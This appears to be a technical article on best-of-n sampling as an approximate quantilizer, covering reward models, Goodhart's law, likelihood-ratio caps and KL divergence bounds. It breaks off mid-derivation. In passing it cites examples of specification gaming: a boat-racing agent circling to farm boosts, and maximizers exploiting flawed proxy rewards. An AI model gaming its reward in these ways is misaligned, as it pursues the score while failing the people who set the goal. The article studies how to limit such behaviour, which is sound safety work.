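# Best-of-n sampling and inference-time search as practical quantilizers

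## Base models, reward models and quantilizers

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n answers to the same question, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. A quantilizer ranks the actions that some trusted source might take and picks one at random from the top few percent. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a way for an AI system to pursue a goal without going to extremes. The two methods are similar, so experiments with best-of-n are also evidence about whether quantilizers work in practice.

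### Answers as a probability distribution

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. To write an answer, a program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

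$$\pi_0(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, so asking the same question twice can yield two different ones. This distribution, before any selection, is called the base policy or, in some papers, the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is the entire answer. In most of the relevant experiments, the base policy is a model that researchers have already fine-tuned on good answers written by people, rather than a raw model trained only on internet text.

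Any particular answer of a few hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer is the combined probability of a class of answers, such as all those that contain a dangerous instruction.

### Reward models and what they miss

Selecting among answers requires a score. For tasks such as summarizing a text, no formula for quality exists, and asking a person to grade every candidate is slow. The usual substitute is a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number in place of text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs on about 65,000 comparisons. A labeller read a Reddit post and two summaries of it and picked the better one. Training then adjusted the reward model $r$ to reduce the loss

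$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two summaries score the same, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point corresponds to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

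The reward model's output is a proxy reward, the score that decides which answer wins. The true reward is the quality people want. The two differ for several reasons, some of which arise before any machine learning takes place. In the summarization project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on only 73%. An earlier project had done worse, as its models wrote summaries that the labellers liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

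Measuring the gap is expensive because only people can provide the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They could then score every answer with both models and measure how the proxy and gold rewards diverged. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up leaves out any mismatch between what labellers mark and what people actually want.

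### Goodhart's law

This problem is known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

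*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the failures that the adage groups together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional and extremal forms matter most for best-of-n.

Regressional Goodhart is the ordinary disappointment that follows from selecting on a noisy measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a basketball coach who drafts players by height alone. Height and ability go together, so the tall team will probably beat a random one. It will also play worse than its height would suggest, because the coach has partly selected for height that brings no skill with it. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise and both follow a bell curve. A one-point gain in proxy reward then brings an expected gain in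 true reward of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

With equal variances, half of every apparent improvement is real, so more selection never makes the answer worse in expectation.

Extremal Goodhart can make the problem worse. Suppose longer answers were always better in the data used to train a reward model. The model then scores longer answers higher, which is correct within the usual range of lengths. But if selection is strong enough, the winning answers become far longer than anything in the training data, where extra length no longer helps and may hurt. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones. Demski and Garrabrant note that tests with weak optimization may not reveal the failure, because the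 proxy works well there.

### The best-of-n procedure

Best-of-n applies an amount of selection that the user can set with one number:

1. Draw $n$ independent answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the base policy for the prompt $x$.
2. Compute the proxy reward $r(x, y_i)$ of each.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward and discard the others.

At $n = 1$, best-of-n sampling is the base policy. As $n$ grows, it approaches a pure maximizer over everything the base policy could write. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, but generation takes $n$ times as much computation for every question. Papers also call it reranking or rejection sampling, though the second name is confusing because statisticians use it for a different procedure.

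The main alternative to best-of-n is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Work on human feedback first used best-of-n as a simpler supplement to reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues produced their summaries mainly with reinforcement learning and used best-of-n to get mildly optimized ones, including for a comparison between their reward model and ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts words shared with a reference summary. OpenAI's WebGPT, which Nakano and colleagues described in 2021, answered questions with the help of a text-based web browser. Its best version relied on best-of-n, drawing 64 answers and returning the one that the reward model scored highest. For Llama 2, which Touvron and colleagues presented in 2023, Meta sampled several answers per prompt and trained the model on the best-scoring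 ones.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor instead started from the expected utility maximizer, which theorists often use to model an ideal agent. It considers every available action and takes the one with the highest expected score, which causes trouble when the score omits something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. It would cause a crash if that made the most money. Real systems had already shown this problem on a small scale. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a boat-racing program that raised its score by circling endlessly to hit the same boost instead of finishing the race.

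Taylor proposed limiting how far the agent may depart from ordinary behaviour, instead of listing everything the score leaves out, which nobody knows how to do. The proposal needs a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take weighted by their likelihood, and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. A $q$-quantilizer sorts the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution's probability, and samples from what remains in proportion to the base probabilities.

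"Top fraction" refers to probability, not a count of actions. Suppose five actions have base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, listed from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. A maximizer always takes the last one, which makes it 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ keeps the top tenth of the probability, which consists of the 0.01, the 0.04, and 0.05 of the 0.15. Dividing by 0.1 gives new probabilities of 0.1 for the top action, 0.4 for the second and 0.5 for the third. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution.

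If an action $a$ has probability $D(a)$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ under the quantilizer, then $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$, because the quantilizer discards some actions and divides the probability of the rest by $q$. A selection rule's likelihood-ratio cap is the largest factor by which it can raise any action's probability, so a quantilizer's cap is $1/q$.

Taylor's cost theorem follows almost at once. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm that the proxy reward fails to count. Nobody needs to know what $c$ is. The expected cost of using the quantilizer satisfies

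$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] &= \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \\
&\le \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \\
&= \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle line uses the cap, together with the assumption that costs are never negative.

If $q = 0.01$ and the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1% by proxy reward. In that worst case, a system that handles 10,000 requests a day would average one disaster a day, compared with one every hundred days under the base distribution. A maximizer has no such limit, and its chance of disaster is 100% if a disastrous action has the highest proxy reward.

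Demski and Garrabrant rearrange the same inequality to choose $q$. If the expected hidden cost under the base distribution is at most $k$, and the designer will tolerate an expected cost of up to $r$, then $q$ should be at least $k/r$. They are somewhat uneasy about this method because lowering $q$ improves apparent performance while raising the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails, and because the calculation assumes there is good reason to trust the base distribution.

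No rule with the same worst-case guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy reward than the quantilizer. If a rule makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and the whole hidden cost lies on that action, the expected cost exceeds $1/q$ times its base value. Any rule with the guarantee must therefore keep every action within the $1/q$ cap. Among these rules, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward because it raises the best-scoring actions to the cap, starting from the top, until the probability runs out. The cap also applies to good answers. With $q = 0.01$, an excellent answer that the base distribution would produce once in a million tries rises to at most one in ten thousand.

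The guarantee depends on the condition that costs are never negative, which means that the proxy may overrate actions but never underrate them. Carey proved that the guarantee vanishes without any limit on underrating, because the actions that the quantilizer discards might have huge hidden benefits and the ones it favours huge hidden harms, with the two balancing out under the base distribution. In that case, only imitating the base distribution has a guaranteed floor.

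Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, training them to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. In one task a two-dimensional robot had to hop forward, and the proxy reward was how far it leaned. On all three tasks, the agent that maximized the proxy exploited its flaws and did badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers beat that agent. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, quantilizing did substantially better on the hopping robot at $q = 0.01$, but somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball, the only task where the theorem applied. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited set of demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the definition, and the results are weak evidence about the exact rule.

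That difficulty helps explain why *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum GreaterWrong last edited in December 2024, still describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. The difficulty is smaller with a language model, because anyone who runs the model can sample directly from its base policy and score the samples, as best-of-n does.

### KL divergence

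The likelihood-ratio cap describes the most extreme change that a selection rule makes. Machine-learning papers more often report an average, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer is under the new policy than under the base policy, averaged over answers drawn from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on answers the base policy rarely gives. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log-ratio from the reward during reinforcement learning, partly to keep the model from writing summaries unlike any in the reward model's training data.

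A cap on the ratio also limits the average. If no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely, the KL divergence cannot exceed $\log 100$, about 4.6 nats, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ reaches that value when no answer straddles the cut-off. But a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small ratio. A policy could give the one-in-a-million disaster a probability of 1% and leave the relative probabilities of the other answers unchanged. The disaster would then be 10,000 times as likely, yet the KL divergence would be only about 0.08 nats. That is less than a fiftieth of the quantilizer's KL divergence, although the policy's chance of disaster is at least a hundred times higher.

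## How closely best-of-n matches a quantilizer

Best-of-n is, as alignment writers often say, a simple way to get something almost as good as a quantilizer. The two rules give different distributions over answers, but best-of-n has the same likelihood-ratio cap as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$, so Taylor's bound on hidden costs applies to it unchanged. With a small modification and enough samples, best-of-n becomes almost exactly a quantilizer.

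### The two rules by percentile

The scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so it helps to replace each score with a percentile. For a fixed prompt and an answer $y$, let $u$ be the probability that an answer drawn from the base policy scores no higher than $y$. An answer with $u = 0.99$ scores at least as well as 99% of what the base policy writes. If no two answers tie, the percentile of a random draw from the base policy is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout that range.

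Best-of-n returns the highest of $n$ independent draws. The highest draw is at or below $u$ only if all $n$ draws are, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile, a short derivation that also appears in the appendix of *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026):

$$p_{\text{best-of-}n}(u) = n\,u^{n-1}.$$

A quantilizer with $q = 1/n$ keeps the top $1/n$ of the probability and multiplies it by $n$:

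$$p_{\text{quantilizer}}(u) =
\begin{cases}
n & \text{if } u > 1 - 1/n,\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}$$

Because the base density is 1, these formulas also give the factor by which each rule changes an answer's probability. With $n = 100$, best-of-n makes an answer at the very top 100 times as likely as under the base policy, one at the 99th percentile 37 times as likely, and one at the 98th percentile 14 times as likely. Answers below roughly the 95.5th percentile become less likely than under the base policy. The quantilizer's factor instead stays at 100 above the 99th percentile and drops straight to zero below it.

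The five actions from the earlier quantilizer example show the same pattern. In order of increasing proxy reward, the quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes the top three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Best-of-10 takes them with probabilities 0.49, 0.31 and 0.10. The remaining 0.11 goes to the two most common actions, which the quantilizer never takes.

Both rules use only the ranking of the answers, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm does not affect either one. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point this out for best-of-n. They conclude that a reward model can rank ordinary answers very well and still choose badly if its errors are concentrated in the top 1%, because at $n = 64$ the winner comes from that top 1% about half the time.

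### Why the cost bound carries over

Best-of-n can return an answer $y$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws is $y$. Each draw has probability $\pi_0(y)$ of being $y$, so the chance that any of them is cannot exceed $n$ times that:

$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y) \le n\,\pi_0(y).$$

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove the same cap. Taylor's theorem needs nothing else about the selection rule, so with a non-negative hidden cost $c$,

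$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[c] \le n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

More simply, the hidden cost of the returned answer is at most the total hidden cost of all $n$ draws, and the expected total is $n$ times the expected cost of one draw.

Neither argument relies on the reward model. The bound would hold even if an adversary looked at the $n$ draws and picked the most harmful one, because it depends only on the answer being one of $n$ independent draws from the base policy. A better reward model improves the answers without changing the bound.

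In the worst case, best-of-n is slightly safer than the matching quantilizer. Suppose harmful answers have a combined base probability of $p$ and the reward model ranks them all above everything else. Best-of-n then returns a harmful answer whenever it draws one, which happens with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. The quantilizer returns one with probability $np$, up to a maximum of 1. For a one-in-a-million disaster and $n = 100$, both probabilities are almost exactly one in ten thousand. If 1% of the base policy's answers are harmful, the probabilities are 63% for best-of-100 and 100% for the quantilizer. But the quantilizer never returns an answer below its cut-off, so with $n = 100$, only best-of-n can return harmful answers that rank just outside the top 1%.

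The condition that the proxy never underrates an answer also carries over, along with a way to relax it. Carey extended Taylor's guarantee to cases where an answer's true reward may exceed its proxy reward, but by no more than some amount $c_{\max}$. The proof again uses only the cap. If the base policy's true reward falls short of its proxy reward by at most $k$ on average, then under best-of-n

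$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true reward}] \ge \mathbb{E}[\text{proxy reward}] - nk - (n-1)\,c_{\max}.$$

The last term grows quickly. With $n = 100$, allowing the proxy to underrate answers by 0.1 points lowers the guaranteed true reward by 9.9 points. So the guarantee is useful mainly when the proxy errs only by overrating answers.

Taylor's optimality theorem does not apply to best-of-n, because best-of-n reaches the cap only at the 100th percentile and gives the leftover probability to lower-ranked answers. Best-of-n therefore has the same worst-case bound as the quantilizer but a somewhat lower proxy reward.

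### Best-of-100 and two quantilizers

The table compares best-of-100 with two quantilizers, one with the same cap and one with the same KL divergence. The figures assume no ties.

| | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, same cap ($q = 0.01$) | Quantilizer, same KL ($q \approx 0.027$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| Chance of an answer from the top 1% | 63% | 100% | 37% |
| Chance of an answer from the top 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% | 3.7% |
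| Mean percentile | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The mean percentile is also the chance that the chosen answer outscores a fresh draw from the base policy. For best-of-100 it is 100/101, since the fresh draw has one chance in 101 of being the highest of the 101 draws. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ returns an answer whose percentile is uniformly distributed between 0.99 and 1, so its mean is 0.995. The KL figure for best-of-100 comes from the standard formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the quantilizer's KL divergence is $\log n$.

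At an equal cap, the quantilizer's average answer is about half as far from the top as that of best-of-100. Best-of-n would need 199 samples to match the quantilizer's mean percentile of 0.995, which would nearly double the cap.

At equal KL divergence, best-of-100 has a higher mean percentile than a quantilizer, 0.990 against 0.987. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that best-of-n achieves essentially the best possible trade-off between KL divergence and win rate against the base policy. The optimal policy's density at percentile $u$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$ for some constant $\lambda$, and best-of-n's density, proportional to $u^{n-1}$, has almost the same shape near the top. At the KL divergence of best-of-100, the optimal policy's mean percentile is higher by less than one part in a million.

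The choice between the two comparisons depends on what the limit is for. Someone worried about a rare disaster should hold the cap equal, because the cap bounds the disaster's probability and a small KL divergence doesn't. With equal caps the quantilizer is better, though only by half a percentile point at $n = 100$. Someone who uses KL divergence as a general measure of how far the model has moved from its usual behaviour will prefer best-of-n. But the best-of-n policy in the table can make an answer 100 times as likely, compared with 37 times for the quantilizer with the same KL divergence.

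### An exact version of the rule

In best-of-n, one number controls both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. Anyone who draws more samples also raises the cap. Sriraman and Block separate the two, with $N$ for the number of samples and $M$ for the strength of selection. They start from the problem of choosing a policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - R_{\max}\,\mathcal{E}_M(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

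where the proxy reward $r$ lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The penalty uses a quantity called the $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence:

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \max\big(\pi(y) - M\,\pi_0(y),\, 0\big).$$

This is the total probability that the new policy places above a cap of $M$ times the base probability. In the earlier example, the new policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to 1%, but its KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. With $M = 100$, the cap for that disaster is one in ten thousand, so the $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence counts 0.0099 of the 0.01 as excess.

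The penalty is just large enough to act as a strict limit. If a policy has some probability above the cap, moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ of that excess to answers still below the cap reduces the penalty by $R_{\max}\varepsilon$. The expected proxy reward falls by at most the same amount, because no two scores differ by more than $R_{\max}$. The move therefore never makes the objective worse, so at least one optimal policy has no probability above the cap.

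To maximize the expected proxy reward with a cap of $M$, the policy gives the highest-scoring answers as much probability as the cap allows. Sriraman and Block show in Lemma 1 that the optimal policy is the base policy restricted to answers whose score reaches the $(1 - 1/M)$-quantile, which is a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$. They derive this from a penalized objective, whereas Taylor derived it from a worst-case bound on hidden costs. A penalty weight above $R_{\max}$ gives the same solution, but a lower weight can give a more complicated one.

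Sriraman and Block don't cite Taylor's paper, so they probably found the rule independently. Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch had already rediscovered quantilization by 2017, as a way of planning with a learned model of the world.

To sample from the optimal policy approximately, Sriraman and Block modify best-of-n as follows:

1. Draw $N$ independent answers from the base policy.
2. Keep the $k = \lceil N/M \rceil$ answers with the highest proxy reward, breaking ties at random. The brackets mean that $N/M$ is rounded up to a whole number.
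3. Return one of those $k$ answers, each with equal probability.

When $N = M$, this is ordinary best-of-n. For larger $N$ the cap stays at $M$, for a simple reason. An answer $y$ appears $N\pi_0(y)$ times among the draws on average, and step 3 returns any particular draw with probability at most $1/k$. The probability of returning $y$ is therefore at most

$$\frac{N}{k}\,\pi_0(y) \le M\,\pi_0(y).$$

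The inequality holds for every $N$, so the cap applies even with too few samples for a good approximation. With $M = 100$ and 10,000 draws, the program picks at random among the best 100, and no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely. Ordinary best-of-10,000 could make an answer 10,000 times as likely.

Extra samples bring the rule closer to the exact quantilizer, as the figures for $M = 100$ show:

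| Samples drawn ($N$) | Answers kept ($k$) | Chance of an answer from the top 1% | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 0.99010 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 88% | 0.99451 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 96% | 0.99495 |
| Exact quantilizer | – | 100% | 0.99500 |

The means follow from Sriraman and Block's formula for the mean percentile, $1 - \frac{k+1}{2(N+1)}$. Ten times as much computation closes nine tenths of the gap to the exact quantilizer, but the whole gap is only half a percentile point, so few users would find the extra computation worthwhile. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the standard choice unless someone needs a guarantee that doesn't weaken as $N$ grows, which their regret bounds are meant to provide.

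The formula also shows that $N$ should be a multiple of $M$. With $M = 100$, going from 100 samples to 101 raises $k$ from 1 to 2 and lowers the mean percentile from 0.990 to 0.985. It takes about 150 samples to return to 0.990. The cap is also lower over this range, about 50 at $N = 101$, so the rule is more cautious than the user asked for.

Sriraman and Block overstate how fast the approximation improves. They write that the total variation distance between the sampling procedure and the exact optimum is at most $1/N$. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of answers. At $N = M = 100$ the distance is about 0.37, because best-of-100 returns an answer from outside the top 1% about 37% of the time and the quantilizer never does. At $N = 10{,}000$ it is still about 0.04. Their appendix instead proves that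 the mean percentile is within about $1/N$ of its limit. The error doesn't affect safety, because the cap is exact at every $N$.

Another way to build a quantilizer is to estimate the cut-off from a batch of trial answers and then sample until a new answer scores above it. This is less reliable because the share of the base policy's answers above the cut-off varies from batch to batch, and a smaller share means a bigger boost to the probability of those answers. If a developer draws 1,000 trial answers and uses the tenth-highest score as the cut-off, then averaged over batches, the very best answers are 111 times as likely as under the base policy, rather than 100 times. The top-$k$ rule avoids this problem because it ranks and selects within a single batch.

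In the comments on a newsletter post from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. For single answers from a language model, sampling and sorting are enough without any training. The remaining problem is to get the same behaviour from a model that answers once, without drawing and scoring a batch for every question.

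### Ties and small samples

The formulas so far assume that no two answers share a score. Ties are common in practice. Short answers recur word for word, and some scorers give whole-number grades. *BOND* (2024) derives the exact probability of each answer in that case. Let $p_<(y)$ be the chance that a draw from the base policy scores below $y$, and $p_\le(y)$ the chance that it scores no higher than $y$. If the earliest draw wins a tie, then

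$$\frac{\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = p_\le(y)^{\,n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{p_<(y)}{p_\le(y)}\right)^{i-1}.$$

The sum has $n$ terms, none greater than 1, so the ratio is still at most $n$. The sum equals the average of $n\,u^{n-1}$ over the percentiles that the tied answers share, so ties flatten the curve. If every answer had the same score, the ratio would be 1 and best-of-n would be the same as the base policy.

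Suppose a scorer grades answers from 1 to 10 and 5% of the base policy's answers get a 10. Best-of-100 returns one of these answers 99.4% of the time, which makes each about 19.9 times as likely as under the base policy. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that treats all the tens alike makes them 20 times as likely, so the two rules almost match, and both are well below the cap of 100. Raising $n$ to 1,000 would change almost nothing, because the tens all have the same score. The KL divergence of best-of-100 is about 3 nats, lower than the 3.6 given by the usual formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula is only an upper bound.

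A quantilizer's definition must specify how to divide a group of tied options at the cut-off. Carey, following Taylor, allows any order. In the example, a quantilizer could sort the tens alphabetically and keep only the last fifth, making those 100 times as likely and dropping the rest. The cap still holds, but the selection is needlessly strong, because the surviving tens are five times as likely as they would be under equal treatment, even though the dropped ones have the same score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which defines quantilizers and best-of-$k$ as separate decision rules, avoids this by sharing the probability among tied options in proportion to their base probabilities. Sriraman and Block's procedure also treats tied answers alike, by breaking ties at random.

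Testing with small samples can also hide defects in a reward model. Suppose the model is reliable except in the top 0.1% of answers, where it favours bad ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction $\delta$ can change the expected true reward by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^n$ of its full range. For $\delta = 0.001$, the limit is 1% with best-of-10, 9.5% with best-of-100 and 63% with best-of-1,000. A developer who tests best-of-10 would probably miss the defect and then encounter it after raising $n$. With Sriraman and Block's rule and $M = 10$, the limit stays at 1% however many samples the developer draws.

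## The KL cost of best-of-n

The 3.6 nats for best-of-100 come from a formula that takes a few lines to derive. The formula gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence, although researchers treated it as exact for several years.

### Deriving the formula

At percentile $u$, best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers that best-of-n returns, whose percentiles also have density $n\,u^{n-1}$:

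$$
\begin{aligned}
D_{\mathrm{KL}} &= \int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\,\log\!\big(n\,u^{n-1}\big)\,du \\
&= \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\log u\,du \\
&= \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the last step, integration by parts gives $-1/n$ for the remaining integral. If best-of-n always returned an answer from the very top of the ranking, the divergence would be $\log n$. The winner usually ranks a little lower, which reduces the average by almost one nat.

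| Samples ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | Logarithm of the cap, $\log n$ | Win rate against the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 99.998% |

Once $n$ is large, doubling it adds only about 0.69 nats of KL divergence. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) concludes that best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimization, since reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per question. Reinforcement learning can go further, although at small KL divergences it improves the objective less per nat than best-of-n does.

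### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues used the formula in 2020 to report the KL divergence of their best-of-n policies, and many later papers did the same. Beirami and colleagues showed that the true divergence can be lower. The formula is exact only if two draws from the base policy have zero probability of getting the same score, and therefore of being the same answer.

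The formula most clearly overestimates the KL divergence when the base policy always gives the same answer. Best-of-n must then return that answer, so the true divergence is zero for every $n$, but the formula gives 3.6 nats at $n = 100$ and grows without limit.

In Beirami and colleagues' coin-flip example, the base policy writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward model scores 1 higher. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all $n$ draws are 0, which has probability $2^{-n}$. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.46 nats at $n = 4$ and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 0.64 nats at $n = 4$ and exceeds $\log 2$ at $n = 5$.

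The formula never underestimates the KL divergence. An answer that the base policy gives 10% of the time covers a tenth of the percentile scale, and best-of-n multiplies its probability by the average of $n\,u^{n-1}$ over that tenth. The formula instead treats each point in that tenth as a separate answer with its own factor. Because $x \log x$ is convex, replacing the varying factors with their average can only lower the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same bound under weaker assumptions, which allow different answers to share a score.

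For long answers the error is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues prove that if all scores differ and no single answer has a base probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta$ at one in a billion, that is 0.002 nats. The error can be larger for short factual answers. In their tests of Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above their tighter bound once $n$ reached about 20.

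Earlier papers that plotted reward against this formula did not overstate best-of-n's performance, because its true KL divergence at each level of reward was at most the plotted value.

### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the exact divergence would require the score and probability of every possible answer. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only $n$ and the base probability $\varepsilon$ of the answer that best-of-n returned, which the language model can supply:

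$$
\widehat{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} = s\,\log\frac{s}{\varepsilon} + (1-s)\left(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n} + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\right).
$$

Here $s = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is the chance that at least one of the $n$ draws is that answer. The estimate is the exact KL divergence for a simplified base policy, in which the returned answer is the best possible and no other answer repeats. The first term covers the case where the draws include that answer, and the second covers the case where they don't.

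If $\varepsilon = 1$, the estimate is zero, which is correct for a model that always gives the same answer. If $n\varepsilon$ is tiny, the estimate nearly equals the old formula. For a returned answer with a base probability of 30% and $n = 20$, the estimate is 1.2 nats, compared with 2.0 from the old formula.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the estimate always lies between zero and the old formula. They conjecture, without proof, that on average it is never below the true divergence, and this held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. A single estimate can be far off when a rare, high-scoring answer may or may not appear among the draws, so they recommend averaging over several runs.

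The estimate assumes that no two answers have the same score, so it can be too high when answers tie. In the earlier example where 5% of answers get a 10, those answers may all be different, each with a tiny $\varepsilon$. The estimate for best-of-100 is then 3.6 nats instead of about 3.0. Using the combined probability of the tied answers, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, corrects this.

### The win rate

The win rate is the chance that best-of-n's answer outscores a fresh draw from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. Without ties, it equals the mean percentile, which is $n/(n+1)$. Beirami and colleagues proved that ties can only lower it. In the coin-flip example, the win rate approaches 75% as $n$ grows, because half of the fresh draws also score 1 and tie. If a model always gives the same answer, the win rate stays at 50% because every comparison is a tie.

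Best-of-100's 99% win rate is measured with the same proxy reward used to select its answers, so it doesn't mean that people would prefer those answers 99% of the time.

### The exponentially tilted policy

The KL formula gives best-of-n's distance from the base policy. As *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out, it doesn't show whether another policy could get more reward for the same divergence. The best possible policy for a given KL budget is the exponentially tilted policy,

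$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z_\lambda},$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward, $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger $\lambda$ uses more of the budget. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at this policy. To see why it is optimal, take any policy $\pi$ and expand its divergence from $\pi_\lambda$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \log Z_\lambda.$$

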